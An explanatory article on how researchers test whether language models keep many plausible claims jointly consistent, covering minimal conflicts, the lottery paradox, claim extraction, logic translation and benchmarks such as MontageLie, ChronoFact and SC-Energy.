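# Testing whether language models keep many plausible claims jointly consistent

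## Why claims that are each plausible can fail together

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write reports, stories and plans that contain dozens or hundreds of separate statements. Every statement in such a text can look reasonable although the text as a whole cannot be true. Three sentences are enough:

- Ana left on Monday morning.
- The drive took three full days.
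- She arrived on Tuesday evening.

Suppose a text says that Ana left on Monday morning, that she drove for three full days, and that she arrived on Tuesday evening of the same week. Any two of these claims are consistent. If she left on Monday morning and drove for three full days, she arrived on Thursday morning. If she left on Monday morning and arrived on Tuesday evening, the drive took less than two days. If she drove for three full days and arrived on Tuesday evening, she left the Saturday before. But all three cannot be true, because the drive takes 72 hours and there are only 48 hours between the start of Monday and the end of Tuesday.

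### Joint consistency, pairwise consistency and minimal conflicts

A claim is a statement from a text or an answer that can be true or false. A set of claims is jointly consistent if all of them could be true at once, given stated background assumptions. It is pairwise consistent if each pair of claims could be true together. The claims about Ana are pairwise consistent but not jointly consistent.

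Whether claims conflict can depend on background assumptions. The three claims about Ana's trip conflict if we assume that the Tuesday is the day after the Monday. But they can all be true if it is the Tuesday of the following week and Ana stayed with a cousin on the way. Anyone who reports a conflict should therefore report the assumptions behind it.

A minimal conflict is a set of claims that cannot all be true but becomes consistent when any one of them is removed. The technical literature calls it a minimal unsatisfiable subset or a minimal inconsistent subset. Ana's three claims form one. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (Song, Son and Lee, 2025) gives an example that doesn't involve arithmetic: a train arrives at either 8 AM or 9 AM, it does not arrive at 8 AM, and it does not arrive at 9 AM. As with Ana's claims, any two of these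 statements are compatible, but all three cannot be true together.

If Ana's three claims are part of a story of thirty, and the other 27 are about the weather, the car and the cousin, the whole story is inconsistent, but those 27 claims play no part in the conflict. In *Towards Large-scale Inconsistency Measurement*, Thimm (2015) calls a claim "free" if it belongs to no minimal conflict, so removing it leaves the inconsistency unchanged. A longer story may contain several minimal conflicts, and they may overlap. A repair makes the story jointly consistent by removing or changing claims, and it must remove or change at least one claim in every minimal conflict. Ana may have left on Saturday, driven for a day and a half, or arrived on Thursday, and choosing between these takes outside evidence as well as logic.

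### How large a minimal conflict can be

Suppose ten guests stayed in a house with nine bedrooms, and each slept in one of them. There are 45 pairs of guests, and for each pair we can claim that the two slept in different rooms. Any 44 of these claims can be true together. For example, if Ben and Carla shared a room and the other eight guests each had their own, only the claim about Ben and Carla would be false. All 45 cannot be true, because the guests would need ten rooms, so the 45 claims form a single minimal conflict.

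A program that compares claims two at a time would make 990 comparisons here and find nothing wrong. Comparing them three or even twenty at a time would not help. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves the general version, in which N guests have N − 1 rooms, for any N of three or more. Since N has no upper limit, no fixed group size is large enough to catch every inconsistency. The paper uses this construction to motivate an algorithm that repairs sets of claims.

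The count also depends on how someone divides the text into claims. If "the house has nine bedrooms" counts as a claim rather than background, the minimal conflict has 46 members. If the text instead says "no two of the ten guests shared a room", that one sentence replaces the 45 claims, and a reader can find the conflict by comparing two sentences.

This matters because pairwise comparison is common. In their review *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) found that most measures of consistency score outputs two at a time and then average the scores. Song and colleagues point out that pairwise checking can also wrongly reject a consistent document, because one false alarm is enough to reject the whole document and each additional pair is another chance for one. If a checker wrongly reports a contradiction in one compatible pair out of a thousand, and its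 errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm about 63% of the time when checking 990 compatible pairs.

In the rooms example, every claim has the same form, so a reader can see what to count. A second construction from He and colleagues lacks that help. It uses a row of lamps, each of them on or off. For each pair of neighboring lamps, there is a claim that the two are in the same state or a claim that they are in opposite states. A final claim is that the last lamp is in the same state as the first. All the claims can be true together exactly when the number of "opposite" claims is even, because each one switches the state along the row and the last lamp has to match the first.

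In symbols, let z₁, …, z_{N+1} be the states of the lamps, written as 0 or 1, and let xᵢ be 0 for a "same" link and 1 for an "opposite" link. The claims are

z_{i+1} = zᵢ ⊕ xᵢ for every i from 1 to N, and z_{N+1} = z₁,

where ⊕ gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones. The set is jointly consistent exactly when x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ x_N = 0.

Changing one link changes whether the whole set is consistent, and changing another reverses the effect, so someone who has read 99 of 100 links still cannot tell whether the set is consistent. Checking each chapter of the text separately also fails, because each part of an inconsistent chain is consistent by itself.

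Abramsky, Barbosa and colleagues (2015), in *Contextuality, Cohomology and Paradox*, study a related case called the liar cycle, a ring of statements in which each says the next is true, except the last, which says the first is false. When the n statements are written as equations, any n − 1 of them can hold together, but all n cannot. They treat the cycle as one case of data that are "locally consistent, but globally inconsistent", and find the same structure in quantum measurements, databases and constraint problems.

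The two constructions prove that large minimal conflicts exist, but not that they are common in ordinary prose. He and colleagues expect most real conflicts to involve only a few claims. The lamp puzzle is difficult only because a running tally has to include every link. He and colleagues connect this difficulty to theoretical work by Hahn and Rofin, which suggests that transformers, the network design behind most language models, have trouble learning parity-like functions robustly. They add that this result sets no direct limit on language models that judge consistency.

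### How plausible the parts of an impossible whole can be

If "plausible" means "probable", there is an exact limit. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the probabilities of n claims that cannot all be true.

1. In every possible case at least one claim is false, so the expected number of false claims, (1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ), is at least 1.
2. Therefore p₁ + … + pₙ ≤ n − 1, and the average probability is at most 1 − 1/n.

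Three claims that cannot all be true can have an average probability of at most 67%. For ten such claims the limit is 90%, and for thirty it is 96.7%. These limits follow from the rule that the improbability of "x and y" is never more than the improbability of x plus that of y. Makinson (2012), in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, states this rule and traces the idea to George Boole in 1854.

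However, an average can hide doubtful claims. In the story of thirty claims that includes Ana's trip, if the 27 free claims are certain and each of Ana's three claims has a probability of two thirds, the average is 96.7%. That is right at the limit, yet three claims are clearly doubtful. The constraint on individual claims is easier to see from the highest probability that every claim in the set can have at the same time. Thimm describes a measure of inconsistency based on this number. It is 1/2 for a claim and its negation, 2/3 for a three-claim conflict, and 1 − 1/k for a minimal conflict of k claims. (The claims reach this value when the k cases in which exactly one claim is false are equally likely.) All 45 claims about the guests can therefore each have a probability of 97.8%. A conflict forces at least one of its claims to be fairly doubtful only if it is small.

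The limit applies to probabilities that one person holds together under the same background assumptions, not to judgements made one claim at a time. A reader who sees only "Ana left on Monday morning" may reasonably give it 95%, and a reader who sees only one of the other two sentences may do the same. Someone who sees all three must lower at least one of these figures. A text can therefore score highly on every claim judged separately even though the claims cannot all be true.

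Philosophers call the extreme case the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg first presented in 1959. A fair lottery has a million tickets and exactly one prize. For each ticket, the claim that it will not win has a probability of 0.999999, which seems high enough for anyone to accept it. But a person who accepts all million claims has accepted that no ticket will win, even though one must. If n claims cannot all be true, the highest probability they can all have is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.999999 when n is one million.

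Kyburg concluded that accepting two statements does not always commit a person to accepting both together. Makinson reached a related conclusion in 1965 from what he called the paradox of the preface. An author believes each statement in a book but writes in the preface that some errors surely remain. The author's beliefs cannot all be true, yet they seem reasonable. A more common reply to the lottery paradox denies that high probability is enough for belief. *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief* (Hawthorne and Bovens, 1999) keeps the link between belief and high confidence, and uses both paradoxes to work out the relationship precisely.

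For someone testing a text, the useful part of this debate is Makinson's later suggestion that a known inconsistency is tolerable when the smallest set of conflicting claims is large and the conflict would be hard to resolve. A long book with a modest preface meets both conditions. Ana's itinerary meets neither, since only three claims conflict and one telephone call might settle the matter. Someone who wants to meet her at the door also needs all the claims to be true at once.

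A long text can be likely to contain a false claim even when its claims are consistent, and this is easy to confuse with inconsistency. If thirty independent claims each have a 95% probability of being true, the probability that all of them are true is only about 21% (0.95^30 ≈ 0.215). The set is still jointly consistent because all thirty claims can be true together. If the set were inconsistent, that probability would be zero.

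The probabilities of individual claims don't always determine whether the claims can all be true together. If thirty claims each have a 95% probability and are independent, the chance that all are true is 21%. If they are either all true or all false, the chance is 95%. They may also be jointly inconsistent, which is possible for thirty equally probable claims only when each has a probability of at most about 96.7%. At 97% each, the probabilities that the claims are false add up to only 90%, so there is at least a 10% chance that all thirty are true. Below the limit, we can tell whether the claims are consistent only by examining how they relate to one another.

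### Four meanings of "consistency"

Researchers who study language models use "consistency" for several properties. Novikova and colleagues found that there is no commonly agreed definition, that researchers tend to write their own, and that some leave the term undefined. Four meanings matter for testing.

Consistency, as described so far, is a property of a set of claims, regardless of who wrote them or how many answers they come from.

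Consistency between repeated samples is agreement among several answers to one question. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sample many answers and keep the most common one. They call this method self-consistency, but "self-consistency voting" is a clearer name because the method counts votes and does not compare the content of different claims. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "self-consistency" much more broadly to mean any required relationship between a model's responses to different inputs.

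*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) defines consistency between paraphrases as behaviour that stays the same when the input's wording changes but its meaning does not. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) points out that many studies generate paraphrases without carefully checking that they keep the original meaning. A model's answer may therefore change because the paraphrase asks a slightly different question, and both answers may be correct.

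Consistency with a source is judged by comparing a claim with a document, such as a summary with the article it is based on. The usual standard is stricter than a lack of contradiction. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a claim as a hallucination if it contradicts the document, misinterprets it, or cannot be verified from it. If the document never mentions the colour of Ana's car, "Ana's car was blue" fails even though it doesn't contradict the document.

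A model's answers can agree across samples and paraphrases and be faithful to the source, yet still be jointly inconsistent. Suppose the diary's entries for Ana's departure, the length of the drive and her arrival cannot all be true. A model might answer "Tuesday evening" for the arrival in all twenty samples and for every rewording of the question, and cite a diary entry that supports it. If its answers on the departure and the length of the drive are just as steady and well supported, the three answers will contradict one another because the diary entries do.

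### Abilities that a test can measure

"Keeping claims consistent" covers several tasks, and a model that can do one may not be able to do another. Ana's trip can illustrate all of them.

- Writing consistent text. The tester asks for an account of the journey and checks the claims in whatever the model writes.
- Spotting a conflict. The model reads a finished account and answers whether all of it could be true. The tester often uses a planted contradiction, an inconsistency put in on purpose, so that the right answer is known in advance.
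- Locating a conflict. The model has to pick out the departure, the duration and the arrival from among the thirty claims. Song and colleagues treat this as a separate task from giving a verdict on the whole set, and ask for the particular statement responsible.
- Repairing a conflict. The model removes or changes claims until the rest are jointly consistent. He and colleagues set the goal of keeping as many claims as possible, so deleting the whole journey would be a poor repair.
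- Answering related questions compatibly. The tester asks separately when Ana left, how long she drove and when she arrived, and then puts the answers together. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) does something similar with logical rewrites of one question, such as its contrapositive (from "if A then B" to "if not B then not A") or a double negation.
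- Meeting stated constraints. The tester fixes the requirements, for instance a departure after Monday noon and no more than eight hours of driving a day, and the model produces a schedule that satisfies all of them.

On a test with related questions, two models can get the same number right but differ sharply in how often they contradict themselves, so the number of correct answers does not show how a model fails. *ChaosBench-Logic* (2026), which tests reasoning about chaotic systems, distinguishes local errors, where the model gets one property of a system wrong, from violations of global constraints, where it calls the same system both random and deterministic.

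A model can also pass most of these tests without checking whether claims fit together. If it writes only "Ana travelled recently", it will never contradict itself. If it answers "inconsistent" every time, it will catch every planted contradiction, and if it deletes all but one claim, what remains will nearly always be consistent. A tester therefore has to measure how much the model wrote, include some texts without contradictions, and record how many sound claims the model kept when repairing a text.

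## Extracting the claims without losing what connects them

Most consistency checks begin with a person or a language model turning a text into a list of short claims, which researchers often call atomic facts. FActScore, a common measure of factual accuracy, uses a language model to split a biography into atomic facts and check each one separately against Wikipedia, then reports the share that Wikipedia supports.

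Splitting a text into separate claims can change what it says. Words such as "he", "until", "because" and "probably" connect one statement to another, and they are easy to drop when writing a list of short sentences. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) surveys 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking and finds no accepted criterion for whether a split preserves the truth of the original.

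### One paragraph, split twice

Consider this paragraph:

> The archive was open on Friday until six, when Ruth locked it and handed Omar the only key. He had left for Lisbon on the five o'clock train that afternoon and did not return until Monday. The archive stayed locked all weekend, so the thief probably took the letter on Friday.

If Omar left town at five and stayed away until Monday, he cannot have taken the key from Ruth at six. Whether a checker can find this conflict depends on the list of claims it receives.

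| Careless claims | Careful claims |
|---|---|
| The archive was open. | The archive was open on Friday until 6 p.m. |
| The archive was locked. | The archive was locked from 6 p.m. on Friday until Monday. |
| She handed him the key. | Ruth handed Omar the only key, at the archive, at 6 p.m. on Friday. |
| He left for Lisbon. | Omar left town for Lisbon at 5 p.m. on Friday. |
| He returned on Monday. | Omar first returned to town on Monday. |
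| The thief took the letter on Friday. | The thief probably took the letter on Friday. The writer's reason is that the archive stayed locked all weekend. |

The careless list contains a false conflict, because "the archive was open" and "the archive was locked" seem incompatible without their times. It also obscures the real one, because if nobody knows when Omar left, he could have taken the key on Friday and caught a train on Saturday. In the careful list, the handover, the departure and the return form a minimal conflict. All three are necessary. Without the claim about his return, for example, Omar could have got off at the next station and been back by six.

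The careful list also includes "at the archive", which the paragraph doesn't state. The conflict depends on this inference, so the extractor should record it as an assumption.

Dropping "probably" can create another false conflict. If readers learn on a later page that the thief took the letter on Monday, this contradicts "the thief took the letter on Friday" but not the claim that Friday was probable. Dropping "so" removes a claim altogether. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both halves are true, so a list of only the halves omits the false claim that one explains the other.

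A common remedy is to rewrite each claim to stand alone, mainly by replacing pronouns with names. Kekatos and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle which period, quantity or population a claim is about. "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025" has no pronouns, but it doesn't specify the measure, the population or the data release, so a second report with a different figure may be compatible with it. Kekatos and colleagues also describe the evidence on splitting as mixed, because splitting can make checking more accurate but also adds errors.

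### Two people under one name

Researchers first measured one of these losses in biographies. Chiang and Lee asked the open model Llama-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley. The model wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer named Dick Hanley, and the death year is that of an American football figure with the same name. The biography describes a man who never existed, but its FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim in it.

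Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people share, with an average of 4.6 people per name, and gave five models Wikipedia passages from which to write biographies. They also proposed a corrected score, D-FActScore. It groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia page that fits the group best, and checks the whole group against that page alone. Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models:

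| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |

Llama-13b-chat ranked above Tulu on the first score and below it on the second. Both models are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. But the flaw in the measure doesn't depend on the model, because any method that checks claims one at a time can rate a merged biography as accurate.

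A test of joint consistency might not catch the error either, since a man can be born in 1936 and die in 1970. Conversely, if an article keeps the two men apart but the extractor files every claim under "Dick Hanley", a checker will find two birth dates for one person and report a conflict that the article doesn't contain.

### True events in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark built from stories that present true events in a false order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she then goes out with John. The false version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

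The benchmark has 1,303 items, each based on a television transcript or a literary text and its summary. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did the rewriting in four steps:

1. It split the true summary into events in chronological order.
2. A program shuffled the events by a controlled amount, measured as the share of event pairs whose order is reversed.
3. The model wrote a new story one event at a time, treating each event as the next thing to happen. It did not see the whole shuffled list, because it tended to restore the original order when it did.
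4. It paraphrased the true summary and each false one using another narrative technique, such as a flashback, without changing what happened when.

Each summary has four false versions. The "easy" one reverses 80–90% of the event pairs, "medium" 55–65%, "hard" 30–40% and "extreme" 5–15%. Ten events make 45 pairs, so an easy version reverses 36 to 40 and an extreme version 3 to 6. Annotators who read 200 of the false versions found that at least 96% changed the meaning and at least 98% kept the events intact.

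Zheng and colleagues then tested 17 evaluators, which score how well a summary matches its source. They measured performance by AUC-ROC, the chance that an evaluator scores a true summary above a false one. Guessing would achieve 50%.

| Evaluator | Easy | Extreme | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Word overlap* | | | |
| ROUGE-1 | 53.9 | 54.1 | 54.0 |
| ROUGE-2 | 54.6 | 54.6 | 54.7 |
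| ROUGE-L | 53.9 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| *Language model reading the whole text* | | | |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.2 | 49.7 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.4 | 50.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.5 | 53.6 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.1 | 54.4 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 51.1 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 60.3 | 54.9 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.4 | 54.2 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.2 | 58.0 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
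| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| *Sentence by sentence* | | | |
| SummaC-ZS | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| SummaC-Conv | 56.5 | 55.7 | 55.9 |
| AlignScore | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| *Claim by claim* | | | |
| FActScore (GPT-4o-mini) | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| *Claims and their order* | | | |
| DoveScore (GPT-4o-mini) | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

GPT-4o-mini scored 64.2% when it read the whole text and 50.5% when it checked separate claims for FActScore. A stronger model would not improve FActScore's result here, because every claim it receives is true. It could well help an evaluator that reads the whole text, since the larger Qwen models did better than the smaller ones and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable than any in the table.

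DoveScore, in the last row, is the alternative that Zheng and colleagues propose. It separates events from descriptions, such as "octopuses have three hearts", whose order doesn't matter. It checks every claim against the source and then compares the order of the correct events in the two texts:

DoveScore = α × S_E × S_EO + (1 − α) × S_D

Here α is the share of claims that are events, S_E is the share of events that are correct, S_D is the share of descriptions that are correct, and S_EO is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. If a summary has eight events and two descriptions, all correct, but half of its event pairs are in the wrong order, it scores 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, whereas FActScore would give it 1.

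The formula also helps explain the weak result on extreme versions. If only a tenth of the pairs are reversed, the same summary still scores 0.92, even if one of those reversals shifts the blame from Mike to Amy. On average, DoveScore beat GPT-4o-mini applied to the whole text by only one percentage point.

The false stories are internally consistent and conflict only with their sources. If the extractor also records how events are related in each text, with claims such as "the violence came before the outing", the conflict appears as an ordinary contradiction between two claims.

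In *ChronoFact*, Barik, Hsu and Lee (2024) show that a single word can express such a claim. Their example sentence states that Yossi Yona began a PhD and became a professor before he joined the Left Camp of Israel party. An earlier fact-checking system split the sentence into three events, losing the word "before", then found evidence for each event and accepted the sentence. But according to the evidence, he joined the party while at university.

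Dates can also produce false alarms. Georgi Andonov played for the football club Botev Plovdiv from 2002 to 2006 and returned in 2009. The earlier system used the first period to reject the claim about his return.

ChronoFact places the events from a claim and its evidence on timelines and compares their order. Barik and colleagues tested it on sentences that each described three to five events, generated from the Wikidata database. It achieved a macro F1 of 85.5%, against 63.4% for the best alternative and 61.9% for GPT-4o. (F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 here averages the F1 scores for the labels "supported" and "refuted".) ChronoFact had trained on similar sentences, while GPT-4o received no examples, so the gap overstates the benefit of timelines. Without the component that judges order, ChronoFact's score fell to 76.9%. In a sample of 50 errors, 82% involved sentences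 without explicit dates.

Even rewording a sentence can reverse the order of events. When Barik and colleagues used GPT to build their dataset, it changed a sentence saying that a man worked as a priest and then studied at a university into one saying that he studied first. They added a second check to remove such cases.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap*, extend the problem to whole news articles. Their dataset, ChronoFake, has 30,706 articles built from dated events in Wikipedia. A program disturbed the chronology in 9,925 of them, for example by reversing neighbouring events or inserting one from another period. It moved only events that shared a person or place and were close in time, so the article still read naturally. Another 10,390 articles tell true events in order, and 10,391 tell them truthfully with flashbacks. The flashback articles matter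 because a detector that only compares the order of sentences with the order of dates would reject them.

The "evidence coherence trap" of the title occurs when a checker finds good evidence for each event but never compares their dates. One real claim was that the US politician Adam Schiff gave his account of a call between President Trump and Ukraine's president before the White House released its memorandum of the call. Both events happened, but the memorandum came out a day before he spoke.

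Their detector, DelSA, works out the order of events in an article, looks for dated evidence for each event, and compares the two orders. It classified 89.2% of the articles correctly, against 81.9% for the best of twelve other detectors. Calling every article true would be right about two thirds of the time. The best of those twelve reads only the article, so some false articles can probably be recognized from their text alone. In one, a post office closes and reopens before it first opens, which a reader can reject without outside evidence. When DelSA was trained only on two other news datasets, its accuracy on ChronoFake fell to 69.7%, little better than calling every article true.

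### Giving each claim a period of validity

Stories need more than an order of events, because each event changes what is true. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *FACTTRACK*, deal with this by giving every claim a period of validity. Their program, FactTrack, reads a story outline and does the following:

1. A language model splits each event into pre-facts, which are true until the event, and post-facts, which are true after it. A fact that holds throughout counts as both.
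2. A post-fact lasts from the end of its event until a later post-fact contradicts it. A pre-fact extends backwards from the start of its event until an earlier pre-fact contradicts it.
3. The program compares the post-facts of earlier events with the pre-facts of later ones. It reports a conflict if the two contradict each other and both hold at the end of the earlier event and at the start of the later one.

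Suppose Ruth locks a door and, in a later event, Omar walks through it while it is open. "The door is locked" is a post-fact of the first event, and "the door is open" is a pre-fact of the second. If nothing happens to the door in between, the periods in which the two facts are valid overlap, and FactTrack reports a conflict. If a caretaker opens the door in between, "the door is locked" stops being valid then, and there is no conflict.

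This assumes that a fact stays true until the text changes it. A story that leaves out the caretaker will be flagged, although many readers would supply the missing step.

The same assumption can simplify a conflict. In the archive paragraph, "Omar is out of town" is a post-fact of his departure and "Omar is at the archive" is a pre-fact of the handover. These conflict without the claim that he returned on Monday. But FactTrack treats the order of events in an outline as their order in time. The paragraph mentions the key before the train, so FactTrack would miss the conflict unless someone rearranged the events first. Lyu and colleagues leave stories told out of order to future work.

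The FactTrack paper tests its method on 90 generated outlines of 39 events each. Human annotators struggled to label the contradictions, so GPT-4 rated each reported pair from 1 (no conflict) to 5. When shown the whole outline, GPT-4 gave an average of 3.13 to pairs found by FactTrack running on GPT-4, 2.86 to pairs GPT-4 found by reading the outline directly, and 1.62 to random pairs. Because GPT-4 was used both to find the pairs and to rate them, the gap between 3.13 and 2.86 is weak evidence that FactTrack works better than direct reading.

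A test on ContraDoc, a set of documents for studying self-contradiction, is more informative because the dataset has its own labels. When asked directly whether a document contradicted itself, GPT-4o-mini almost always answered no. Of the documents it flagged, 89.3% did contain a contradiction (precision), but it flagged only 5.6% of the contradictory documents (recall). With FactTrack, the same model's recall rose to 62.8% and its precision fell to 52.7%, so nearly half of the documents it flagged contained no contradiction. Lyu and colleagues attribute these errors to borderline contradictions and ambiguous sentences that the model split wrongly.

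### Translating claims into logic

Some checks go further and translate the claims into formulas for a solver, a program that decides whether a set of formal constraints can all hold. The careful claims about Omar might become:

- Handed(Ruth, Omar, key, Friday 18:00)
- Away(Omar, from Friday 17:00 until Monday)

Both formulas match their sentences, but a solver will find them compatible because it treats "Handed" and "Away" as symbols without meaning. To detect the conflict, it also needs the rule that nobody can receive a key at the archive while away from town. Omitting this rule during translation hides the conflict, and adding a false rule can create a conflict that the sentences don't contain.

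A solver's answer is guaranteed only for the formulas, not for the original sentences. Kekatos and colleagues call the result of a mistranslation a "confidently wrong certificate". The text may be consistent even when the solver correctly computes a minimal conflict among the formulas.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, measured how often this goes wrong with real confidentiality agreements. Each of five models translated contract clauses and statements about them into logic, and the Z3 solver checked whether each clause implied the statement, contradicted it or left it open. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as translator, 74.5% of the answers were correct. The other four models ranged from 42.1% to 60.3%, and always choosing the most common answer would have scored 48%.

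For all five models, the solver missed contradictions (2.0% to 7.7% of all examples) more often than it reported false ones (0.5% to 4.7%). A solver can therefore report that a set of claims is consistent because the translation left out the assumption that connects them.

People also disagree about which assumptions a translation may add. Two annotators trained in formal reasoning agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disputes were about whether a clause implied a statement or left it open.

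Formulas that run without error can still be wrong. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports tests of eight systems that translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In one system, 87.2% of the translations passed Lean's checks, but only 57.7% also had the right meaning. Across the eight systems, this gap ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. Newer models seem to do better. An automatic judge rejected 54 translations from two recent models, but a review found that only 4 of them were mistranslated.

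There are several ways to check a translation:

- **Ask another model.** For *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 looked for invented, altered and missing premises. In 50 cases that the researchers checked by hand, it rejected some formulas that were logically equivalent to the correct ones and missed six subtle errors, such as one predicate replacing another.
- **Translate back.** A model turns the formula into English, and someone compares the result with the original. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) reports few errors in such back-translations but warns that the return step can add its own, particularly with complex formulas. An error in the first translation can also carry over into the English.
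- **Compare independent translations.** Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, derive possible readings of a sentence with grammar-based tools instead of a language model. A solver then tests whether any of them is logically equivalent to the model's formula. If the check is inconclusive, the system gives no verdict.

Clark and Katz report that their system had near-perfect accuracy on the sentences for which it gave a verdict, and that model judges and back-translation did substantially worse. The system's main advantage is its independence, because a language model that misreads a sentence may misread it again when it checks its own work.

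A tester can look for missing rules, like the one about Omar, by running queries with obvious answers, such as whether Omar could have received a parcel at the archive on Saturday. If the solver returns yes, the translation still lacks the rule that connects being away with what a person can do in town. Comparing formulas with sentences one by one will not reveal this gap, because both of Omar's formulas match their sentences.

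## Checking a set of claims with a language model and repairing it

Translating ordinary prose into logic is slow and error-prone, so researchers often use a language model, called a consistency judge, to check whether a group of claims can all be true. The judge can compare the claims two at a time or process the whole set at once. If the set is inconsistent, a tester also wants to find which claims conflict and how to make the set consistent by removing as few as possible.

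### Comparing claims two at a time

Thirty claims make 435 pairs (30 × 29 ÷ 2). Suppose a judge checks every pair and wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of compatible pairs, with independent errors. It would then flag a consistent set with probability 1 − 0.99^435, or about 98.7%. To flag only 5% of consistent sets, its error rate on compatible pairs would have to be at most about 1 in 8,500.

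The true figure is probably below 98.7%, because real errors tend to cluster. A judge that misreads one claim may report contradictions between it and several others, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer sets. But even a perfect pairwise judge would miss conflicts that appear only when three or more claims are considered together, such as the one in Ana's itinerary.

Many false alarms come from missing context. In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in workplace policies, where a general rule in one sentence often has an exception in the next. They planted 100 contradictions in a local government's personnel documents, which contain 1,755 clauses and so more than 1.5 million pairs. A program retrieved clauses on similar topics, and a small language model narrowed them to 490 suspicious pairs, including 92 of the planted contradictions.

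GPT-5.1 then judged each pair. Given only the two clauses, it raised 29 false alarms and confirmed 81 of the planted contradictions. Given also the five clauses on either side of each one, it raised 5 false alarms and confirmed 76. The same method, followed by a manual check, uncovered five real contradictions, three in a university's regulations and two in US federal personnel policies. Pairwise checking can therefore be useful where most conflicts are direct, provided the model is also given the surrounding text.

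### Training a model to score the whole set

The Set-Consistency Energy Network (SC-Energy) takes all the claims together as input and outputs a single number, called the "energy". Low energy indicates a consistent set. Song and colleagues built the network on RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Each training example contains a consistent set C and a similar but inconsistent set I. Training reduces the loss

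max(0, E(C) − E(I) + α),

where E is the energy and α is a margin of 0.01. The loss is zero if the inconsistent set scores at least 0.01 higher than the consistent one. If C scores 0.300 and I scores 0.304, the loss is 0.006, and training adjusts the network to widen the gap. Afterwards, a threshold chosen on separate examples turns the energy into a verdict.

Song and colleagues also merge sets to create harder comparisons. Here C is a consistent set, I is an inconsistent set, and CC, CI and II are unions of two such sets. Six of the eight comparisons train the network to score C and CC below I, CI and II. The other two rank inconsistent sets by degree of inconsistency, with CI below I and I below II.

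Under this ranking, a conflict counts for less when it appears among more sound claims. This is a choice to treat consistency as a matter of degree, since adding sound claims to a set that cannot all be true does not resolve the conflict. The ranking might also make a single conflict harder to detect in a long report where nearly every claim is sound.

There are two datasets:

- **Set-LConVQA** contains answers to questions about pictures. A consistent set might say that a desk is brown and not pink, and the inconsistent version changes one answer so that the desk is both. Every conflict includes a contradictory pair.
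- **Set-SNLI** combines descriptive sentences using "if", "or" and "not". Some of its conflicts work like the earlier example of the train, in which no two statements contradict each other.

Sets in both datasets average between three and four statements, and the tests also include unions of up to four sets. The table gives macro F1 for the labels "consistent" and "inconsistent".

| Method | Set-LConVQA | Set-SNLI |
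|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pair by pair | 0.566 | 0.493 |
| GPT-4o, whole set | 0.926 | 0.710 |
| SC-Energy, trained on Set-LConVQA | 0.987 | 0.432 |
| SC-Energy, trained on Set-SNLI | 0.508 | 0.981 |
| SC-Energy, trained on both | 0.969 | 0.941 |

Answering "inconsistent" every time would score 0.416, so GPT-4o's pairwise results are poor. Song and colleagues also trained their own pairwise models and tried ignoring some of the pairs these models flagged. The models did best when a set could have roughly 20–40% of its pairs flagged and still count as consistent, but Song and colleagues consider this rule unsound. In a set of 30 claims, one contradictory pair is only 0.2% of all pairs, so the rule would miss it.

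SC-Energy did well on the kind of data it had trained on and badly on the other kind. Further training on 200 Set-SNLI examples raised the score from 0.432 to 0.727, still far below 0.981. Using such a network on reports or stories will therefore probably require labelled examples of them. An ordinary two-label classifier trained on both datasets did about as well as SC-Energy.

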